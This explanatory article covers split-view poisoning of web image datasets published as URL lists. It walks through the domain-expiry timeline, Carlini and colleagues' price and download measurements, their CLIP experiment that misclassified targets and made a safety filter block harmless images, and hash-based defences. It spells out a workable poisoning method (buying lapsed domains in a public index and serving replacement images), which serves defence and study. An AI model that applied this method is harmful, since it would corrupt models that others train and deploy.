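# Content integrity checks against split-view poisoning through expired domains and changed URLs

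## How training datasets refer to web content

Split-view poisoning is an attack on machine-learning datasets that are published as lists of web addresses. The curator of such a dataset visits millions of images or pages and publishes their addresses. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the content from those addresses, often months or years later. By then, someone else may control some of the addresses and may have replaced the content, in which case the trainer downloads different data from what the curator saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues introduced the attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They also estimated the price of carrying it out by buying expired domains listed in a dataset, and found that $60 was enough to start attacking some large datasets.

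### Why curators publish addresses instead of files

Image datasets were distributed as lists of URLs before today's large models existed. The SBU1M dataset of 2011, about a million Flickr photographs with their users' descriptions, came as a CSV file of URLs, according to the survey *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016). LAION-400M, which the non-profit LAION released in August 2021, also uses URLs, for 413 million pairs of images and English captions. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the public part as a 50 GB table in which each row holds a URL, a caption and some metadata, such as the image's size and a score for how well the caption matches the image. LAION kept the images themselves, 10 TB at 256 by 256 pixels, for internal use because of licensing.

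At larger scales, storage alone would be reason enough to distribute URLs instead of images. LAION-5B, the successor to LAION-400M, lists 5.8 billion pairs of image URLs and captions, and Carlini and colleagues put its images at several hundred terabytes. LAION wrote in the datasheet to *LAION-5B* that it could not offer an archive because of the size, and could not guarantee that the samples would continue to exist.

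Some datasets also list URLs instead of storing content to protect privacy. *RedCaps* (2021), a dataset of captioned images from Reddit, contains only URLs, both to respect Reddit users' privacy and to save storage. This gives the people concerned some control, because a photograph deleted by its host is missing from every later download of the dataset. The LAION-5B datasheet recommends this route to people who want to withdraw consent. Attackers rely on the same property, since whoever controls a URL decides what later downloads retrieve from it.

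LAION describes its datasets in *Questions, answered* as "simply indexes to the internet" and says it discarded the photographs after computing its scores. It holds that European and German copyright exceptions for text and data mining allow it to publish such indexes, and it tells people who want a picture removed from the web to contact the site that hosts it.

Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) complain in *Public Domain 12M* that everyone who trains on a dataset of links has to download the images again, and that such datasets decay after release. *LiT* (2021), a paper on matching images with text, used only 10 million of the 12 million pairs in Conceptual 12M because the other URLs had expired. Some newer releases still don't include the images. When LAION (2024) reissued LAION-5B without its known links to suspected child abuse images, the new version again consisted of text and links.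 Users of the captions released with *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) get the source images from those images' own public releases, matching them by URL, file hash or another key.

In what Carlini and colleagues call a *distributed* dataset, the curator publishes an index, and each user downloads the content from the original websites. In a *centralized* dataset, the curator stores the content and provides it to users. Examples include Wikipedia's regular dumps and the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Two people who download the same Wikipedia dump a year apart get the same text, even if the articles have since changed. An attacker therefore has to alter the content before the snapshot is taken. One way is to make a malicious edit just before the snapshot, which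 is known as frontrunning poisoning. Image datasets can also be centralized, as the Flickr collection YFCC100M is, but few curators of web-scale image datasets have been willing to store the images and accept the legal risk.

LAION-400M mixes the two kinds. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) took its URLs and captions from Common Crawl, a stored archive, by searching the metadata files for image tags with alt text, the short description that a web author attaches to an image. They downloaded the images from the live web, so each picture was whatever the server returned that day. They then ran CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3.

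### Notation

An index is a list of N pairs (url_i, c_i), where c_i is the caption or label. The curator visits url_i at time t_i and receives the content x_i. If x_i passes the filters, the curator adds the pair to the index but does not store x_i there. A *client*, meaning anyone who downloads the dataset to train on it, visits url_i at a later time t_i' and receives x_i'. The client then trains a model on x_i' and c_i.

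This arrangement does not guarantee that x_i' equals x_i. The URL may have stopped working, so that there is no x_i' (link rot), or it may now return something else (content drift). Most drift is presumably innocent, as when a site recompresses its pictures to save bandwidth. In split-view poisoning, an attacker deliberately makes x_i' differ from x_i, while url_i and c_i stay exactly as the curator published them. Carlini and colleagues use a distinction from the programming language C to explain that people treat these datasets as pointers to constant data, when they are constant pointers to data that can change.

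### Poisoning, backdoors and hashes

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model makes a mistake the attacker chose. The mistake may affect a single input, such as one photograph that the model misclassifies. With a *backdoor*, which is more general, the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker wanted.

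Split-view poisoning could work even on a dataset of hundreds of millions of noisy web images. Large models tolerate a great deal of random error in their labels, but an attacker designs poisoned examples to push the model in one direction. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier attacks that worked with as little as 0.001% of the data, which would be about 4,000 images in LAION-400M. Most earlier research assumed that an attacker could get such examples into the training set, and split-view poisoning is one way to do so.

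The standard tool for detecting changes to a file is a cryptographic hash, a function H that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. If the curator publishes H(x_i) beside the pair, the client can compute H(x_i') and compare. If the hashes match, x_i' is for all practical purposes identical to x_i.

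A hash check shows only whether an image file has changed. It cannot distinguish a malicious replacement from a photograph that its owner has resized, and it does not show that the original x_i was harmless. No one can recover a lost image from its hash. The LAION-400M table, as LAION first published it, had no column for hashes.

### How a domain name changes hands

The holder of a domain name doesn't own it outright but leases it through a registrar, a company that sells registrations. A registry keeps the master list of names for each ending, such as .com. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, sets minimum rules for generic endings like .com and .org, while country endings such as .de have their own rules.

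Under ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, the registrar must warn the holder about a month before the registration expires, about a week before, and, if the holder has not renewed, within five days after. During the auto-renew grace period that follows, the registry extends the registration automatically and the registrar decides whether to keep the name or delete it. Hedlund (2022), in *ICANN Contractual Compliance Enforcement of the ERRP & EDDP*, gives 45 days as the standard length at the registry, but ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) notes that registrars set their own periods, from 0 to 45 days.

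If the registrar deletes the name, a 30-day redemption grace period begins. During this time, only the previous holder can recover the name, and the registry must switch off DNS for the name, the lookup service that turns it into the location of a server. Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle*, a registry operator's timetable, adds a final five-day stage called pending delete, after which anyone can register the name. The name therefore becomes available between 35 and 80 days after expiry, and URLs on the domain return nothing for at least the last 35 days.

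Many expired names never go through this process. Hedlund, who ran ICANN's compliance department, reports that many registrars auction names during the auto-renew grace period, which the rules permit, and transfer them directly to the highest bidder. Since the registrar has not deleted the name, there is no redemption period, and the rule that the old site must stop working for at least eight days before deletion may not apply either. In ICANN's 2025 consultation, the World Intellectual Property Organization suggested that names rarely seem to reach expiry or deletion. These impressions come from complaints and court cases rather than measurements. If they are right, a URL in a dataset can change from its old content to an attacker's without failing in between.

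These rules may change. After a November 2025 meeting, the council that makes ICANN's policy for generic domains was still asking its member groups whether the expiry policies needed more work. Payne reminded the groups of this question in *Expiration Policies*.

### One pair, from collection to download

Suppose a walking club runs a website at harbourwalks.example (an invented name standing in for a .com address). One page shows a photograph, lighthouse.jpg, with the alt text "red lighthouse at dusk". In June 2021 a curator finds the image tag, downloads the photograph, checks that it matches the alt text, and adds a row to the index with the URL and the caption. The curator then discards the photograph, and the index comes out in August.

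The club later folds, and its domain registration expires on 1 March 2023. The registrar waits the full 45 days and deletes the name on 15 April. The redemption period runs until 15 May, and the pending-delete period runs until 20 May. An attacker who has searched the index for lapsed domains registers this one for the ordinary fee on the day it becomes free. The attacker wants image models to mistake a certain ferry for a lighthouse, so the new server at harbourwalks.example answers every request for lighthouse.jpg with a picture of the ferry.

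What a client receives now depends on the date:

| Download | Content at the URL | What the client trains on |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The club's photograph, so x_i' = x_i | A lighthouse, with the caption "red lighthouse at dusk" |
| Late April 2023 | None; the name does not resolve | Nothing, because the pair is lost |
| September 2023 | The attacker's picture, so x_i' ≠ x_i | A ferry, with the caption "red lighthouse at dusk" |

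The row in the index stays the same when the content at its URL changes. A client that downloads the dataset later probably uses img2dataset, the tool that LAION released with LAION-400M, which fetches each URL, resizes the image and stores it next to its caption. One machine can process 100 million images in 20 hours this way, so nobody is going to inspect each one. An attacker who has bought an expired domain doesn't need to know when a client will come, because the server returns the same image for as long as the attacker keeps paying for the domain.

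A single ferry image would barely affect a model trained on 400 million images. A real attacker would look for cheap domains that host many of the listed images, or for domains whose captions already contain the words the attack needs.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

That last point follows from the threat model, the assumptions Carlini and colleagues make about the attacker's powers. Their attacker has little money and no special skill. The attacker knows the index because it is public, and can serve any content at a small number of its URLs, but cannot edit captions or add or remove rows. In the example above, the caption already contained the word "lighthouse", so the attack had to fit it. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the curator, the index maintainers, and the developers of the download software are honest, and that clients do not check what they receive against what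 the curator saw.

An attacker can also swap images without buying a domain, by breaking into a working website or altering unencrypted traffic on its way to the client. Carlini and colleagues leave out these methods because including them would only make the attack stronger, so their analysis understates some of the danger.

The assumption that the curator is honest matters more, at least for the defences. A published hash is only as trustworthy as whoever computed it. Even an honest curator may compute the hash from a file downloaded after the attacker gained control of the URL. The web pages behind LAION-400M date from 2014 to 2021, but LAION downloaded the images over a few months before the release, and some of the domains could have changed hands in the years between. For those rows, x_i would already be the new owner's file, and a client who later compared hashes would find a match.

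## Poisoning an image-text dataset through expired domains

Whoever buys an expired domain controls what is served at every old link to it, including links in a dataset's index. Criminals exploited this long before anyone applied it to training data. Carlini and colleagues cite cases in which buyers took over the old addresses of defunct banks, or of JavaScript files that other websites still loaded, and used them to spread malware or steal data. Other buyers took over email addresses tied to the domain or showed advertisements.

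In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked ten real datasets for domains that an attacker could buy. They bought some of these domains to count the visitors, and separately trained a model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some images. The first version of the paper appeared in 2023. The final version, which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024, has newer prices and three more datasets, so some numbers differ between the two.

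### Which domains an attacker could buy

Seven of the ten datasets pair image URLs with captions that a program extracted from web pages. The other three, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, are older datasets of mostly celebrity faces that label each URL with the person's name.

Carlini and colleagues call a domain *expired* if it has no DNS record. They looked up every domain name in the datasets from data centres in two different places, once in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned NXDOMAIN, the reply that a name does not exist. This rule screens out most temporary faults, but it also misses domains that lapsed between May and August, so the count is probably slightly low. The schedule cannot have applied to COYO-700M, an image-text dataset released on 30 August 2022, or to the three datasets from 2023, so the researchers must have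 checked those separately.

An expired domain is not always for sale, because a name also stops resolving during the redemption and pending-delete periods. The team therefore called an expired domain *buyable* only if at least one registrar explicitly offered it for sale in August 2022. They left out names that a registrar advertised but that already belonged to squatters, who register names to resell them. Buying from squatters is often slow and expensive.

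The researchers asked for prices only for the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. LAION-400M draws on 5.6 million domains, so they have no prices for nearly all of its smaller domains. This is presumably one reason the paper gives the buyable shares as minimums.

### What the images cost

Say that a domain d hosts n_d of a dataset's N images and costs p_d dollars a year. An attacker who wants as many images as possible sorts the buyable domains by p_d / n_d, the price per image, and buys from the cheapest upwards until the money runs out. If S is the set of domains the attacker ends up with, the attacker controls this share of the dataset:

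(sum of n_d over all d in S) / N

Ordinary registration fees don't vary much, so in practice this mostly means buying the domains with the most images first.

Using July 2023 prices from the registrar Google Domains, Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. At $10 to $12 per registration, $60 pays for five or six domains. 0.01% is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M but only six in PubFig.

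The table below gives some of the team's results. CC-3M is Conceptual Captions, the smaller predecessor of Conceptual 12M, and LAION-2B-en is the English part of LAION-5B. The shares and download rates in the last two columns are minimums, and the image counts for $1,000 are the share multiplied by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Released | Images in the index | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
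|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% (about 230,000 images) | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% (about 750,000) | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% (about 200,000) | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% (about 14,000) | 33 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% (about 2,600) | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% (about 610) | 7 |
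| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% (about 190) | 15 |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of their images on expired domains. In the three 2023 releases that the team added later, the share is between 0.09% and 0.24%. Age doesn't fully explain this, because COYO-700M is newer than LAION-400M and has twice the share. An attacker who cares about the number of images would still prefer the newer datasets, which are thousands of times larger than PubFig.

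LAION-400M has about 2.9 million images on expired domains, but an attacker with $1,000 could buy only enough domains to control some 200,000 of them. A larger budget seems to add little. In the first version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues estimated that $10,000 would buy control of 0.06% of LAION-400M, compared with 0.05% for $1,000 in the final version. One possible explanation is that a few domains host most of the buyable images, so the first purchases bring nearly all the benefit. Another is that the team checked prices only for the top 10,000 domains, so the calculation leaves out any smaller domains the attacker could buy with the remaining money. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

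The change of budget also explains why two ranges are cited. The share of 0.02% to 0.79% comes from the $10,000 column of the first version, while the share for $1,000 is 0.01% to 0.61%.

### Exposure on the day of release

Many of these datasets were already years old in August 2022. Someone who downloaded PubFig in 2011 would have received most of its pictures from their original owners, and no later domain purchase could affect that copy. A client who downloads a new dataset promptly might therefore seem safe.

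COYO-700M was released while Carlini and colleagues were doing their study, and they tested its domains the same day. They found that 0.1% of the images, about 750,000, were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy. Even a client that downloaded the dataset immediately could not have gotten these images from whoever owned the domains when the curators collected the data.

The reason is that the curators took nearly a year to collect the dataset. They visited each URL at its own time t_i but published all the URLs at once, so the images from the first weeks were most of a year old on release day. If a domain's registration lapsed a month after an early visit, the name could go through the expiry process and be on open sale long before the index came out. Before the release, an attacker could only guess which lapsed domains the index would contain, but once it was out, anyone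 could look them up. An attacker who registered a few that day would have controlled them before almost any client downloaded the images.

### Counting the downloads

The attack would affect no one if everyone trained on copies that their coworkers had made years earlier. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought domains from each of the ten datasets and monitored who visited them.

For each dataset, they chose the three buyable domains that hosted the most images and three others at random. Carlini said in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, a 2023 workshop talk, that these domains gave control of 0.01% of each dataset. A simple server recorded the time, full URL and headers of every request, along with a hash of the visitor's IP address. The team also obtained certificates for the domains so that encrypted requests would reach the server. The server ran for twelve months from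 August 2022 and received about 15 million requests a month, or six a second.

Much of this traffic had nothing to do with datasets. Web crawlers visit old domains, and people follow old links. To pick out the real downloads, the team assumed that each client uses a single IP address, and counted an address as downloading a dataset in some period if it passed two tests:

- **Recall:** the address requested at least 90% of the dataset's URLs that the team controlled, including at least one from each of the six domains.
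- **Precision:** at least 50% of the address's requests to the team's domains were for URLs in the dataset.

The recall test excludes a person who follows an old link to one photograph. It also excludes a crawler that explores only one domain, because nothing but the index connects that domain to the five others. The precision test excludes crawlers that request everything, including many pages outside the dataset.

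For CC-3M, the server received 51,000 image requests a month, from 2,401 addresses in total. The precision test alone left 2,007 addresses and 43,000 requests, and the recall test alone left 70 addresses and 32,000 requests. Both tests together left 64 addresses, fewer than 3% of the total, which made 28,000 requests, more than half of the total. The paper lists CC-3M at 29 or more downloads a month but doesn't explain how this relates to the 64 addresses, which may have accumulated over a longer period.

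Two further observations support the count. First, the URLs in these indexes are in random order, and when the team plotted the requests for Conceptual 12M over time, most clients had followed exactly that order, which is hard to explain except as a dataset download. Some clients took a few hours and others several weeks, and some split the list into chunks and downloaded them in parallel. Second, in 77% of the traffic, the requesting program gave its name as one particular version of Firefox from February 2020, running on Ubuntu. Few people were still browsing with that version in 2022, but img2dataset had exactly this name in its code.

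Even the least popular dataset, LAION-1B-nolang, the part of LAION-5B whose captions have no clear language, had at least two complete downloads a month. The actual rates were probably higher, because a download split across twenty machines looks like twenty addresses that each fail the recall test. The team also saw some clients pause and resume from a different address. People are most likely to use many machines for very large datasets, so the undercount may be worst there.

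Carlini and colleagues give another reason for the low numbers at the top of the table. People rarely download a dataset of billions of images in full. They more often download a smaller dataset derived from it, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. A client downloading the smaller dataset requests only some of the team's URLs, so it fails the recall test and isn't counted. It would still have received an attacker's image if the smaller dataset contained one of the attacker's URLs.

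Carlini and colleagues report more than 800 downloads over six months, although their server ran for twelve. The monthly minimums for the ten datasets add up to 115, or 690 downloads in six months and 1,380 in twelve. Neither figure matches the reported total well, so the monthly rates are safer to use than the total.

None of these clients received a poisoned image. The server answered every image request with a "not found" error, which download tools skip, so the clients ended up with the same data as if nobody had bought the domains. In slides on the study, Carlini and colleagues condense the server to a few lines of code, in which one true-or-false variable determines whether visitors get this error or a file called poison.jpg. Each domain's home page explained the research and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody asked for one. It also said the team would let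 the domains expire again after the study. If they did expire, some of the most useful domains for poisoning these datasets became available to buy again.

### Training a model on replaced images

Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on a poisoned copy of LAION-400M to show that an attacker could do damage with so few images. Earlier work had poisoned such models on datasets of about 3 million images and let the attacker write the captions too. LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger, and someone who buys a domain must use the captions already in the index.

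CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and training moves each image's embedding closer to its caption's. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. To classify an image, CLIP picks the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. In the experiment, the labels were the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If a thousand captions that mention apples are all paired with the same picture of something else, training should move that picture's embedding towards the embedding of the label "apple".

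The team searched for ImageNet classes whose names appeared in at least 1,000 captions of images on cheap buyable domains, and chose ten such classes. For each class they then did the following:

1. They selected 1,000 image-caption pairs from buyable domains with the class name in the caption.
2. They picked one unrelated image, which CLIP would not normally put in that class.
3. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with this one and left the captions as they were.

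All the domains needed for the ten classes together had to cost no more than $1,000.

The second set of attacks aimed to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, block harmless images. The filter compares an image's CLIP embedding with a list of "not safe for work" (NSFW) concepts, mostly sexual ones, and blocks the image if it is too close to any of them. The team chose ten harmless images and, for each, 1,000 image-text pairs that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe and whose images were on domains that could be bought. They replaced the images in those pairs with the harmless one, again within a budget of $1,000.

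Training CLIP from scratch is expensive, so the team put all twenty attacks into the same dataset and trained one model on it. They used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, with the fairly small ViT-B-32 architecture. Training ran for 32 passes over the data in batches of 3,072, on 16 A100 graphics processors.

The misclassification attack succeeded for six of the ten target pictures (60%), and the attack on the filter succeeded for about 90%. Carlini and colleagues give the filter result as "above 90%" in the main text and 90% in the appendix. Nine of ten is more likely, because with ten pictures anything above 90% would mean all ten.

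Each target required 1,000 of the dataset's 408 million images, or about 0.00025%, which is a quarter of the 0.001% used in the earlier attacks. The main text gives this figure correctly, but the appendix to the first version gives 0.000025%, which is too low by a factor of ten. All twenty attacks together used 20,000 images, or about 0.005% of the dataset.

This is less than the 0.01% that $60 buys, but the experiment did not necessarily cost less than $60. Someone who buys the cheapest domains gets about 41,000 images with whatever captions they happen to have. An attacker targeting a particular label needs a thousand captions that contain the right word, and may have to buy more domains, or more expensive ones, to find them. If the word is rarer, the attacker might not find a thousand at any price. The team allowed up to $1,000 for each set of ten targets, and chose the ten classes because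 enough captions were available.

The success rates are also rough. If the ten pictures were independent trials, six successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%, and nine with a rate from 55% to nearly 100%. They weren't quite independent, because they all depended on one training run. The team also used only one type of model and one number of images per target. The results show that the attack can work at this scale, but not how many images an attacker would need for a larger model.

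Carlini and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates or mismatched pairs before training, either of which would make the attack harder. A thousand copies of the same picture are easy to find, and a client who removes duplicates would delete nearly all of them. A client who scores the downloaded pairs with an existing CLIP model, as LAION did when it built the dataset, would probably drop a picture whose caption has nothing to do with it. An attacker could respond by varying the copies or disguising the mismatch, but Carlini and colleagues did not test whether the attack would still succeed.

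Each attack changed the model's answer for one picture the team picked in advance. The team did not test whether other photographs of the same object would fool the model, and did not try to plant a backdoor in this model.

### Looking for earlier attacks

The attack had been possible for years before anyone described it, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used it. They considered a domain suspicious if its images had changed since the dataset's release and it had changed owners in the same period. They compared images either by cryptographic hash, which detects any change to the file, or by CLIP embedding, which captures the picture's general look. The date of the last purchase in the registration records showed whether the domain had changed owners.

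They began with CC-3M, for which they had the original images, and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. Comparing the images by overall appearance turned up one domain that matched the pattern. It belonged to a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing the files exactly turned up two more, but both still belonged to their original owners. Their DNS records had lapsed temporarily, and the owners had re-encoded the images.

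The squatter presumably did not intend to poison the dataset, but the advertisement had the same effect as split-view poisoning. Anyone who downloaded CC-3M at that time would have trained their model on the advertisement, paired with the captions of the lost photographs.

For LAION-400M, the team compared the November 2021 release with their own downloads from April and August 2022. They had only the embeddings of the original images, so they treated an image as modified if the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99. By this strict standard, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million (45% of the dataset) by August. About three quarters of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The team inspected a random sample of a few thousand domains and the 700 with the most changes. None looked malicious, and many still belonged to the original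 owner, while others were for sale or had removed content.

A small or careful attack could have escaped this search. In LAION-400M, the few thousand domains the team checked were about 0.1% of the 4.2 million with changed images, so they had a good chance of finding an attack only if it was large enough to put its domain among the top 700. In CC-3M, they skipped domains with ten or fewer images, but an attacker who chooses domains by caption could use many small ones. An attacker could also alter a picture in ways that hardly change its CLIP embedding.

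The August download would also have missed poisoned images that someone served in June 2022 and took down in July, though every client that downloaded them in between would have kept the bad copies. A server can also send different files to different visitors. No comparison could reveal an attacker who already controlled a domain when the curator first visited. Purchase dates in registration records are also an imperfect guide to ownership.

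The search makes it unlikely that anyone was running a large and obvious attack on LAION-400M in 2022. It is much weaker evidence against attacks of the size that Carlini and colleagues simulated, which used a thousand images per target. They did not run this search on the other eight datasets.

### Developments since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the study's domain lookups, price survey or download count, so its numbers are from 2022 and 2023. Some of the conditions have changed since then. Six of the indexes now come with cryptographic hashes, for example, which protect clients who check them. The reissue of LAION-5B removed only 2,236 links, far too few to affect the share of images on expired domains. There seems to be no public report of an attacker poisoning a training dataset through an expired domain.

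New owners registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains to Redirect Traffic* (2026). SC Media's *Cybercriminals invest millions in expired domains for illicit activities* (2026), which summarizes research by the security company Infoblox, puts this at nearly one in five new registrations. One criminal group spent about $7 million on more than 10,000 expired domains, which it used for illegal streaming and controlling malware.

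That comes to roughly $700 per domain, far more than the registration fees in the study by Carlini and colleagues. The group was paying for visitors and for a good reputation with security software. Someone poisoning a dataset needs neither, because the dataset's index already directs downloaders to the domain, and can use names that other criminals don't want. Heavy demand for expired domains could still raise prices or take the best ones off the market. It also leaves more of the old URLs pointing to servers whose new owners have no interest in the original pictures.

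Clients still download datasets from their URLs and still receive changed images. *LEMoN* (2024), which presents a method for finding wrong labels, used the smallest version of DataComp, a newer index of web images and captions. By November 2024, only 9.96 million of its 12.8 million images could be downloaded. Some of the images the method flagged as mislabelled no longer fitted their captions at all, and the paper names changes after indexing as one of the causes.

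*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* reports on a much larger download of DataComp, in progress in April 2026, in which img2dataset had tried 372 million URLs and retrieved 76% of them. For 10.9 million URLs, or 2.9%, the download failed because the hostname could not be found in DNS. This share is higher than the share Carlini and colleagues found on expired domains in any of the web-scale datasets they tested, but the two are not directly comparable. Carlini and colleagues required four failed lookups spread over three months, whereas a temporary fault could have caused some of the 2026 failures. A lookup also fails when a site's owner has removed one subdomain, such as images.example.com, but still holds the registration for example.com. The failure count therefore does not show how many of the 10.9 million URLs were on domains that anyone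 could buy.

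## Checking downloads against cryptographic hashes

To let clients detect changed images, Carlini and colleagues propose that curators publish a cryptographic hash of every file they saw.

### How the check works

1. The curator visits url_i, receives x_i, and computes h_i = H(x_i) from the raw file, before resizing or converting it.
2. The curator publishes rows of the form (url_i, c_i, h_i) instead of (url_i, c_i).
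3. The client later visits url_i, receives x_i' and computes H(x_i').
4. If H(x_i') = h_i, the client keeps the image and its caption. Otherwise the client discards both.

In the walking club example, a client who downloads the indexed files in 2022 receives the club's photograph, finds that its hash matches and keeps it. A client who downloads them in September 2023 receives the ferry image, finds that its hash doesn't match and drops the pair. That client loses a training example, but would have lost it even if nobody had bought the domain. Buying more domains doesn't help the attacker, because each replaced file fails its own hash check.

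The check needs little storage or computation. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for the 5.8 billion images of LAION-5B need about 190 GB. The images came to 240 TB in a download that Beaumont (2021) describes in the documentation of *img2dataset*. Beaumont's figures also imply an average image of about 130 KB, which a modern processor can hash in under a millisecond, while resizing it takes several. The main drawback is that websites alter many pictures for harmless reasons, and a strict comparison discards those too.

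Carlini and colleagues call the protection against split-view poisoning perfect, but they make three assumptions that can each fail in practice: that the curator hashed each file before any attack, that every client receives the same untampered index, and that the download software checks each file against its hash.

### Hashes computed too late

A curator who fetches a file after an attacker has taken over its URL publishes the hash of the attacker's file. If the original owner later recovers the domain and restores the original photograph, clients will reject it because its hash doesn't match.

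The gap between finding a URL and downloading its image can be long. For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built CommonPool, a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The URLs and captions came from Common Crawl files dating from 2014 to November 2022, but the team downloaded the images between December 2022 and March 2023. Some images may therefore be about nine years newer than their captions. The hashes record what the servers returned at download, even if a domain had changed owners since the crawl.

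An attacker in 2020 could not have known that CommonPool would exist. By 2022, however, the index of LAION-5B was public, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two datasets overlap substantially. If someone bought domains from that index in 2022 and was still serving bad pictures from them that winter, the pictures could have entered CommonPool with valid hashes. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

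Gadre and colleagues removed sexual images, toxic captions and near-copies of test images from the DataComp pool, but none of these filters would catch a photo of a ferry captioned as a lighthouse. Clients who train on DataComp-1B, the best subset the team found, have some extra protection because the team chose its images partly by their CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its caption.

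LAION-400M has a similar problem. Its hashes appeared more than a year after the index, and only after Carlini and colleagues had reported the attack. LAION had kept only resized copies of the images, whose hashes would not match the files on the web, so the published hashes presumably come from a later download, by which time many of the images had changed.

A hash computed after a dataset's release is still useful, because clients can use it to detect later changes to the content. If a domain in LAION-400M then lapses and an attacker buys it, a client that checks the hash will reject the new file. But clients can't tell from the hash whether the reference file was the one LAION originally paired with the caption.

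### Hashes that don't cover the image

A dataset index can include hashes that offer no protection against split-view poisoning. Carlini and colleagues found that in the "joined" version of LAION-5B, which LAION released, the hash covers only the text of the URL and the caption. Split-view poisoning changes neither, so the hash stays the same whatever the server returns. It can identify a row, for instance when someone combines two tables, but it can't be used to check the image.

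Each row in CommonPool has both a SHA-256 hash of the image and a *uid*, a 128-bit hash of the URL and caption. Gadre and colleagues used the uids to remove repeated pairs from the crawl. Teams that enter the DataComp competition submit their chosen training set as a list of uids. Two teams with identical lists may have trained on different images if they downloaded them at different times, and the lists would not show the difference.

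COYO-700M has a third kind, a perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes but which an attacker can forge.

Beaumont's example command for checking LAION-5B uses MD5, an older hash function with a known weakness. Cryptographers can create two files with the same MD5 hash if they design both, but they cannot find a second file that matches an existing one. MD5 therefore still stops the standard attack, in which the club's photograph and its hash are already fixed and the buyer of an expired domain would have to match them.

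Checking MD5 hashes would not stop an attacker who owned the site before the curator visited it. They could prepare two pictures with the same MD5 hash, show the curator the harmless one so that it passes the filters, and later serve the other to clients. SHA-256 prevents this because nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

### A tampered index

An attacker who can edit the index can replace h_i with the hash of a malicious file. They don't need an expired domain, because they can also change the URL or the caption. An attacker could break into the curator's account on a hosting site to edit the index, or offer an altered copy on another site.

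A client can detect an altered copy of the index by checking one more hash, computed over the entire file. The client has to get this hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as the published paper. The curator can also sign the index with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm who issued it. Neither method helps if the attacker edits the index before the curator hashes or signs it.

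### Downloaders that ignore the hashes

PubFig and FaceScrub, two small datasets of celebrity faces, had cryptographic hashes years before anyone described split-view poisoning. PubFig added them in version 1.2. Neither dataset came with an official downloader, so people wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset checked the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program afterwards.

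The usual downloader for the larger datasets is img2dataset, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to it for verifying SHA-256 hashes.

The option, verify_hash, defaults to None, which leaves the check off. To turn it on, a client must specify which column of the index holds the hashes and which hash function produced them. Beaumont recommends the check to people who want to be "extra safe" but warns that some of the images it drops are still good.

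A second setting, compute_hash, is on by default and makes img2dataset compute the SHA-256 hash of every raw image and save it with the caption. A client who forgot to turn on verification can therefore compare the saved hashes with the published ones later, if both use the same hash function. Hashing the stored images instead won't work, because img2dataset resizes and re-encodes them by default.

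Gadre and colleagues published the CommonPool hashes specifically to guard later downloads against poisoning. Users who follow the DataComp instructions run a script that fetches the index and then downloads the images with img2dataset. The instructions cover how to skip the images or fetch additional CLIP features but do not mention checking hashes, so most people who follow them probably train on unchecked images.

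This could affect many people. Hong and colleagues report that users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times from Hugging Face, the site that hosts them, including half a million times in October 2024. These are downloads of the index and its smaller subsets, and many were probably not followed by a full download of the images. There seem to be no figures for how many clients turn on verification.

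### Which datasets publish hashes

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. Six now have them: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes. COYO-700M has only a perceptual hash, and VGG Face has none. The researchers also published a backup set of hashes for the datasets where they had the original files or something close to them.

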